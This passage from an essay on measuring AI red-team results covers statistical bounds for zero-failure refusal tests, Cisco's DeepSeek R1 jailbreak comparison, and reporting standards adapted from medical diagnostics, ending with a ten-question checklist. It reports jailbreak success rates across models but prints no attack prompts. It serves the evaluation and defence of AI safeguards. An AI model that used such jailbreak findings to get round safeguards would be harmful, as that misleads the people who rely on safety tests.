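If models A and B both pass all 100 prompts, A's failure rate can exceed B's by at most the share of prompts on which only A fails. With no such prompts among the 100, the 95% upper bound on that share is 2.95%. The same bound applies to B. The test therefore establishes equivalence within 3 percentage points but not within 2. Establishing it within 1 point would take 299 prompts without a failure from either model.

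Anthropic writes that Opus 5 matched Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, with zero successful attacks with auto mode. If the 129 scenarios are independent, these scores show that the models' failure rates are within about 2.3 percentage points of each other. Whether that is close enough depends on the harm. One model could still fail a hundred times as often as another, for example in 2% of such scenarios rather than 0.02%, because two scores of zero can never rule out a large ratio between failure rates.

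A developer who wants to show only that a new model is no worse than the old one needs one half of the equivalence test, called a non-inferiority test, which also requires a margin. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would defeat the test's purpose, because a wide enough margin would make any two models count as equivalent.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For two models tested on separate samples, with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed per model is roughly

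n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model. A two-sided test, which would also detect a rise, needs 4,670. The formula gives the following for other rates:

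| Failure rate falls from | To | Prompts per model, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 44 |
| 10% | 5% | 341 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 37,000 |

Fifty prompts can be enough to compare two very unsafe models, but tests with the usual prompt sets would usually miss a halving of a low failure rate. Kaur simulated a fall from 1% to 0.5% and found that a test would detect it 22.6% of the time with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% of the time with 400 HarmBench prompts. With 100 prompts there is practically no chance, because a two-sided McNemar test can find a significant difference only if there are at least six prompts on which only one model failed, and a model with a 1% failure rate fails on six or more of 100 prompts less than once in 1,000 tests.

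Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more prompts than putting a limit on one model's rate. No failures on 299 prompts is enough to put a model's rate below 1%, but distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes more than ten times as many prompts. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a new model's failure rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that it is lower than the previous model's.

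Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed to compare them, depending on how much their failures overlap. If the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails, about 1,350 shared prompts would be enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If the failures are unrelated, sharing prompts barely reduces the number needed.

### Ranking many models

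Leaderboards compare dozens of models at once, so many differences can appear by chance. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page covers 81 models on 100 blunt requests about severe harms. If all the models were equally safe and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 162 of the 3,240 possible pairs would appear to differ.

Suppose all 81 models had a true failure rate of 2% and failed independently of one another. About 11 would be expected to get perfect scores, and there would be a 72% chance that at least one model failed six or more times. If one did, a McNemar test between that model and one with a perfect score would give a p of about 0.03 or less, even though both had the same true failure rate.

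The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 3,240 pairs, p has to be below 0.05/3,240, or about 0.000015. A model would then need at least 17 failures in 100, instead of six, to be distinguishable from one with a perfect score. Comparing 80 models with a single one chosen in advance takes only 12 failures. The correction is strict, and less wasteful versions exist, but any of them would leave long stretches of a 100-prompt leaderboard in no particular order. (The actual SimpleSafetyTests scores include intermediate ratings, so these thresholds apply to a pass-or-fail version of the test.)

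Another option is to sort models into broad grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports grades such as "Poor" and warns that they are substantially uncertain because of prompt sampling, judge errors and variation between responses. Grades avoid a false order among similar models, but two nearly identical models can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

### Cisco's comparison of DeepSeek R1

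Cisco's January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1 is small enough to check against every condition, though newer models have since replaced all those it covered. Cisco reported that R1 failed on all 50 requests and that this contrasted "starkly" with other leading models, which had shown at least partial resistance. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists failure rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other four models.

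Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, failed on 48 of the 50 prompts (96%), and R1 failed on all 50, so their results differ only on the two prompts that Llama resisted. If the models were equally safe, two differences would both favor the same model half the time, so p is 0.5. Llama did show partial resistance, as Cisco wrote, but two refusals are too few to justify calling it safer than R1. They don't prove the models are equally safe either, because the 95% upper bound on the share of requests that R1 alone would fail is 12%, and a real gap of several points could easily exist.

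o1 failed on 13 of the 50, so 37 prompts separate it from R1, all in the same direction. Fair coins would do that about once in 69 billion tries. The result would survive any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. With five rivals to compare with R1, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of refusals a rival needs from six to eight, and o1 had 37. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because the 95% Wilson interval for o1's failure rate runs from about 16% to 40%.

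Even with chance ruled out, the gap could have several explanations. Cisco did not report how many tries its attack had per request. If both models faced the same number of tries, the comparison is fair at that number, but o1's rate might have been much higher with more. It is also unclear which OpenAI model Cisco tested, because the method description names o1-preview, an earlier version, while the results refer to o1.

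Cisco credited o1's "model guardrails" with blocking most attacks, and these may have included filters around the model. Anyone could download R1 and run it without filters, but Cisco did not report whether it tested R1 that way or through DeepSeek's own service. The 37-prompt gap may therefore reflect a difference between two products more than between two trained models. The judging could also have widened the gap, because Cisco's human checks covered the successful jailbreaks and would not have caught any that were missed. Misses could only have lowered o1's score, since R1's was already 100%.

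The comparison also gives little support to Cisco's suggestion about DeepSeek's cheap training methods, because Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained without those methods, failed on 48 of the same 50 requests.

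## What a report should contain

Cisco's write-up left out details of the test that would have taken only a few more sentences to include. Studies of diagnostic tests used to have similar gaps, so medical researchers agreed on a list of what every such study should report.

### STARD and QUADAS

The list is called STARD, short for Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies. Researchers and journal editors published it in 2003 with 25 items, and a 2015 revision has 30. STARD does not set a minimum sample size or forbid any design. A study that compares severe cases with healthy volunteers can satisfy every item if the people who ran it describe what they did.

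Another tool, QUADAS, is for judging how well a study was designed. People who review many studies at once use its 2011 version, QUADAS-2, to rate each study's risk of bias in four areas: the selection of patients, the test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. They also rate how well the patients, test and reference standard match the question they want to answer. The QUADAS-2 paper advises against combining the ratings into a score, because one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise sound study.

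STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts STARD to studies in which software makes the diagnosis, for example by reading X-rays. It adds or changes 18 items on matters such as where the data came from and whether the software works equally well for different groups of patients. In red teaming, the judge corresponds to the diagnostic software and the model being tested is more like the patient, so the new items apply most directly to the judge, which is often an AI model too.

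Many of the original items have a close equivalent in red teaming:

| Authors report under STARD | Red-teamers could report |
|---|---|
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | Where the prompts came from and how the testers chose them |
| How severe the disease was, and what other conditions the healthy group had | The number of prompts of each topic and style, including harmless ones |
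| A diagram of how many people entered, left and completed the study | How many prompts the testers wrote, dropped, sent and scored |
| The reference standard and the reason for choosing it | Who labelled responses by hand, and under what definition of failure |
| Whether people reading one test knew the result of the other | Whether the labellers saw the judge's verdict or the model's name |
| How they handled unclear and missing results | How they counted vague, garbled or cut-off responses |
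| Accuracy with 95% confidence intervals | Failures and trials, with an interval |
| Where the study and its full plan are registered | The same |

The flow of cases matters because testers often try prompts out before the real test. Suppose they write 120, drop 20 that "didn't work properly" and report 100 refusals out of 100. The score is unaffected if they dropped the 20 before seeing any of the model's responses, but if they dropped them afterwards, the 20 may include failures. A flow diagram with a reason for each dropped prompt lets readers tell which happened.

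Unclear responses can change a result just as much. If a model clearly refuses 94 of 100 requests and gives garbled replies to the other six, the testers have three ways to count them:

| Treatment of the six unclear responses | Result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as refusals | 0 of 100 | 2.95% |
| Leave them out | 0 of 94 | 3.1% |
| Count them as failures | 6 of 100 | 11.5% |

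All three can be defended, and a developer who chooses after seeing the responses will be tempted by the first.

Blinding is easy in red teaming, since software can hide a model's name from the people who attack it or label its responses. Gray Swan already tests models anonymously in its public contests. Blinding prevents testers from trying less hard against a model they expect to be safe, although an experienced tester may recognise a model by its style.

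### Whether STARD improved reporting

Reporting improved slowly after STARD. Nynke Smidt and colleagues counted how many of the 25 original items appeared in diagnostic studies in 12 medical journals before and after the list came out. Daniël Korevaar and colleagues later repeated the count.

| Year of the studies | Articles | Average number of items reported, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124 | 11.9 |
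| 2004 | 141 | 13.6 |
| 2012 | 112 | 15.3 |

Nine years after the list's publication, the average study still omitted about two-fifths of its items. Reporting improved more for some items than for others. Between 2000 and 2004, the share of articles that described the severity of disease rose from 23% to 53%, while the share with a flow diagram rose only from 2% to 12%.

STARD may not have caused all of this improvement. A before-and-after comparison has no control group, and reporting may have been improving anyway. In the 2004 count, journals that had adopted STARD did not improve noticeably more than those that had not. I expect a voluntary checklist for AI to do no better, because a journal editor can send a paper back, while a developer publishes its own system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests). Outsiders could still use the checklist to point out what a system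 card omits.

### Kaur's template for clean results

Kaur has proposed a reporting template for red-team tests that found no failures. It has 22 fields for each model and each category of harm. Most cover quantities from earlier sections, such as the trial unit, the exact counts, the responses per prompt, the correlation between prompts and the attack's success rate against a positive control. The others include how consistently the model behaves when a request is reworded and how it performs against kinds of attack that the testers held back.

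One field is for the strongest claim the test supports. Kaur ranks five possible claims and calculates how many prompts each requires. The second column below gives Kaur's figures for an unsafe failure rate of 1%, and the third gives the results of the same formulas for a rate of 5%. "Safer" means failing half as often.

| What a clean result allows the tester to claim | Prompts needed at 1% | At 5% |
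|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | any number | any number |
| The odds shift twofold towards the safer model | 138 | 27 |
| A model with the unsafe rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 59 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 89 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 178 |

With 100 refusals, a developer worried about a 1% failure rate can claim only an upper bound, while one worried about a 5% rate can make every claim except the last. So the developer has to decide what failure rate would be unacceptable before using the score to support anything beyond the bound.

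Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold all the data the template needs seems too optimistic. One field is for the attack's success rate against acceptable models, which Kaur elsewhere calls harder to estimate than the rate against unsafe ones. Another is for the distance between the test prompts and each kind of real use, including attacks. A developer might be able to work that out from its own records, but an outside tester usually could not.

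The template also lacks fields for the judge's error rates and for the target system's version and filters. Running the positive control through the same judge would reveal some of the judge's misses, but not those specific to the model under test.

### Other proposals

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define what they are measuring before they measure it. They call this definition a probabilistic threat model, and it has three parts: what counts as a successful attack, the range of harmful goals that attackers might have, and the conditions they work under, such as whether they can develop an attack on the target itself. A textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab turns their analysis into four practical rules:

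- State how the failure rate combines repeated tries.
- Check the judge separately for each model and each attack.
- Check that the prompts ask for real violations.
- Give intervals that allow for the judge's errors as well as for chance.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks that test whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. It does not cover red teaming, though the paper notes that the two share many considerations.

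Several STREAM items would improve a red-team report. STREAM requires developers to give the exact model version, the active safeguards, an example question with a response, and the results that would have "ruled in" or "ruled out" a dangerous capability. It includes the safeguards item partly because some developers have published results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. STREAM also covers what happened after the test, including how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

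### Official guidance

Official guidance on reporting evaluations is recent, and much of it covers other kinds of test. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against extending a result beyond its intended scope. That advice suits a fixed prompt set with an automated judge, but an interval based on the usual standard error would have zero width for a perfect score.

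Government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, have produced shared guidance called *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But it explicitly excludes red teaming, even automated tests of refusals, and the interpretation of results, so it offers no official advice on what 100 refusals mean.

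The post *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's industry ministry (ISED) covers evaluations in general and discusses jailbreak tests directly. It recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the developer, describe how they checked the judge, and almost always give confidence intervals. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100, with an interval from 74% to 89%.

The newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift studies and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's ability to do a task compared with, say, an internet search. They would help answer how much time the chatbots saved, which the GAO tests left open, but they don't show how to report a refusal score.

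The four most relevant proposals overlap less than one might expect:

| Item | Kaur's template | Stanford AIMS Lab's rules | STREAM | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and content of the prompts | Partly | Whether they ask for real violations | Type and an example | Yes |
| Exact failures and trials | Yes | No | Number of items and runs | No |
| Tries per request | Yes | Yes | Number of runs | Single or repeated use |
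| Check of the judge | No | Yes, by model and attack | Yes | Yes |
| Interval | Yes, adjusted for similar prompts | Yes, including judge error | Some measure of uncertainty | Yes |
| Positive control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model version and settings | No | No | Yes, with safeguards | Yes |
| Decisions made in advance | Smallest effect to detect | No | Whether registered | No |
| Conflicts of interest | No | No | No | Yes |

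Of the four templates, only Kaur's includes a positive control, but it leaves out the judge. A developer could follow any one of them in full and still omit something that changes what a clean result means.

### How current practice measures up

Kaur reviewed nine documents, three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Only one gave exact counts for any result. The newest dates from May 2025, and some later disclosures are better. For example, Anthropic's 2026 reports on Claude Opus 5 and auto mode include the number of attack scenarios and the attempts per scenario, so readers can calculate bounds themselves. Two documents from one company don't show that the whole industry has changed.

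*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. All three were published before the standard, so they could serve as a small baseline for any later before-and-after study of STREAM.

Gray Swan's tracker is a public record of tests run by an outside company rather than by the developers. In early December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan states that it tests each new release and publishes every result, which would prevent developers from showing only their best scores. The company also lets readers report errors and keeps a public list of changes.

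Readers comparing two models need to see the number of attempts next to each percentage. The tracker's front page gives only percentages for its misuse scores. On chemical misuse, for example, it lists 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A gap of that size could easily be chance if each figure came from 1,000 independent attempts, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if each came from 10,000.

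Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders cannot check them for badly written prompts the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked the political ones. Gray Swan has also built a benchmark with AI developers, so readers have reason to look at the independence policy that the tracker links to.

### A checklist for a clean result

The following ten questions combine these proposals with the problems described in earlier sections:

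1. Which system did the testers use, with what version, settings and filters?
2. Who wrote the prompts, how did the testers choose them, and which did they drop?
3. How many prompts were there of each kind, and how many shared a template?
4. How many tries did each prompt get, and what counted as a failure?
5. How many failures and trials were there, and how did the testers count unclear responses?
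6. How often does the judge miss real failures or mark harmless responses?
7. What is the confidence interval for the whole set and for each kind of prompt?
8. Does the same test catch a model known to be unsafe, and does the tested model still answer harmless requests?
9. Who ran the test, what did they decide in advance, and what other tests did they run?
10. What claim does the result support?

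Suppose a developer announces: "Model X refused 100 of 100 harmful requests." With invented details, a full statement might read:

> In October 2026, the developer tested Model X, version 2.1, at temperature 1 with its usual filters. A contractor had written 1,000 requests for help with fraud, half plain and half disguised, with no shared templates. The developer drew 50 of each kind at random and dropped none. Each request got five tries and counted as a failure if any response gave usable help. An automated judge flagged none of the 500 responses as failures, and none was unclear. On responses labelled by people, the judge had flagged 45 of 50 real failures and none of 200 harmless responses. Allowing for the judge's misses, the 95% upper bound on the share of such requests that would succeed within five tries is 4.6%, or 9.1% for disguised requests alone. An older model with a known weakness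 failed on 21 of the 50 disguised requests. Model X answered 94 of 100 harmless questions about fraud. The developer registered the plan beforehand and ran no other tests of this kind. The result supports the claim that Model X resists most fraud requests like these. It does not cover other harms or attackers who adapt to the model, and it is not evidence that Model X is safer than its competitors.

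The 4.6% is 3.62% divided by 78.2%. The 3.62% is the upper end of the two-sided interval for no failures in 100, and the 78.2% is the lower end of the interval for the judge's sensitivity. This assumes that the judge spots Model X's failures as reliably as it spotted those in the labelled set.

The older model's result shows that the test can detect a serious weakness to disguised requests. The test is more likely to miss a mild weakness, because a model that failed on 5% of disguised requests would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50.

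Few news stories have room for 200 words on method, but one sentence can cover the main points: "Model X resisted all 100 fraud requests in a test with five tries each, but up to 4.6% of similar requests might succeed." This is less catchy than the original headline, but readers are much less likely to mistake it for proof that the model is safe.

### The cost of reporting

Careful reporting can easily cost more than the test. Cisco spent less than $50 on its test of six models. Model X's developer labelled 250 responses to check a judge. At a minute each, that would take about four hours, and an expert's time would probably cost more than $50. Kaur's template has to be filled in once for each category of harm, so a benchmark with 12 categories would require 264 entries per model.

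Much of the checklist takes almost no extra work, though, because the testers already know how many prompts they sent, how many tries each one got and which filters were on. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a shared format can even save work, because several teams often write a model report in a hurry and would no longer have to decide what to include. The judge check and the positive control take more work, but a tester can partly reuse both as long as the judge and the attacks stay the same.

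ISED suggests matching the level of disclosure to the possible harm, which seems right to me. A researcher who tries 50 prompts on a small open model can skip the positive control and make a modest claim, but a developer who cites a clean result as a reason to release a powerful model should include one.

### Prompts that are unsafe to publish

A report can disclose most of the checklist without revealing the wording of any prompts, as the statement about Model X does. Counts, intervals and the judge's error rates are of little use to attackers. Publishing the prompts themselves is riskier, because prompts that work would help attackers and publishing any test set risks letting it into training data.

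Readers who can't see the prompts have to trust the developer that the prompts were good. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and printing a statement from that party in the report. ISED also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the weaknesses. The public would get a description of how the testers built and checked the prompt set, possibly with artificial examples, while trusted bodies could see the real prompts.

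Developers accept this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate". Under that wording, companies decide when an assessment is appropriate. The value of a reviewer's statement also depends on the access the reviewer had, so the statement should cover what the reviewer saw, who paid for the review and whether the developer could edit the text.

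Leakage is harder to prevent, since a developer could train on artificial prompts modelled on the published ones. ISED therefore thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially, and considers the exact amount an open question. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the hidden prompts. NIST has started something similar for AI tests in selected areas. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models on exclusive data.

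### Box-ticking

A report can satisfy every item on a checklist and still describe a worthless test. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and any two judges would agree on how to apply it, but the resulting failure rate would have nothing to do with safety. STREAM is deliberately limited to the quality of the reporting and does not assess the quality of the test.

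Medicine uses STARD to get the facts reported and QUADAS to judge them. Red teaming has several candidates for a reporting standard but no widely used equivalent of QUADAS. The four areas of QUADAS-2 would be a reasonable start. A reviewer could rate the risk of bias from the choice of prompts, the attack, the judge, and any missing prompts or responses. As with QUADAS-2, it would be a mistake to add up these ratings, because "9 out of 10 on the checklist" would soon become as misleading as "100 of 100 refused".

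If developers had to register each test beforehand, readers would notice when one ran five sets of prompts and published only the set that produced no failures. No checklist filled in afterwards can expose this. Kaur proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling method and the rule for deciding whether to release the model.

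Expert red-teamers can register the number of campaigns, the time allowed for each and the definition of success before testing begins. They can leave the attacks themselves open, since they may need to see how the model responds before planning them. They should still publish unexpected findings from outside the plan, labelled as exploratory, as STARD already recommends for analyses that researchers did not specify in advance. A failure is real even if nobody planned to look for it, but a clean result is hard to interpret without knowing what else the testers tried.
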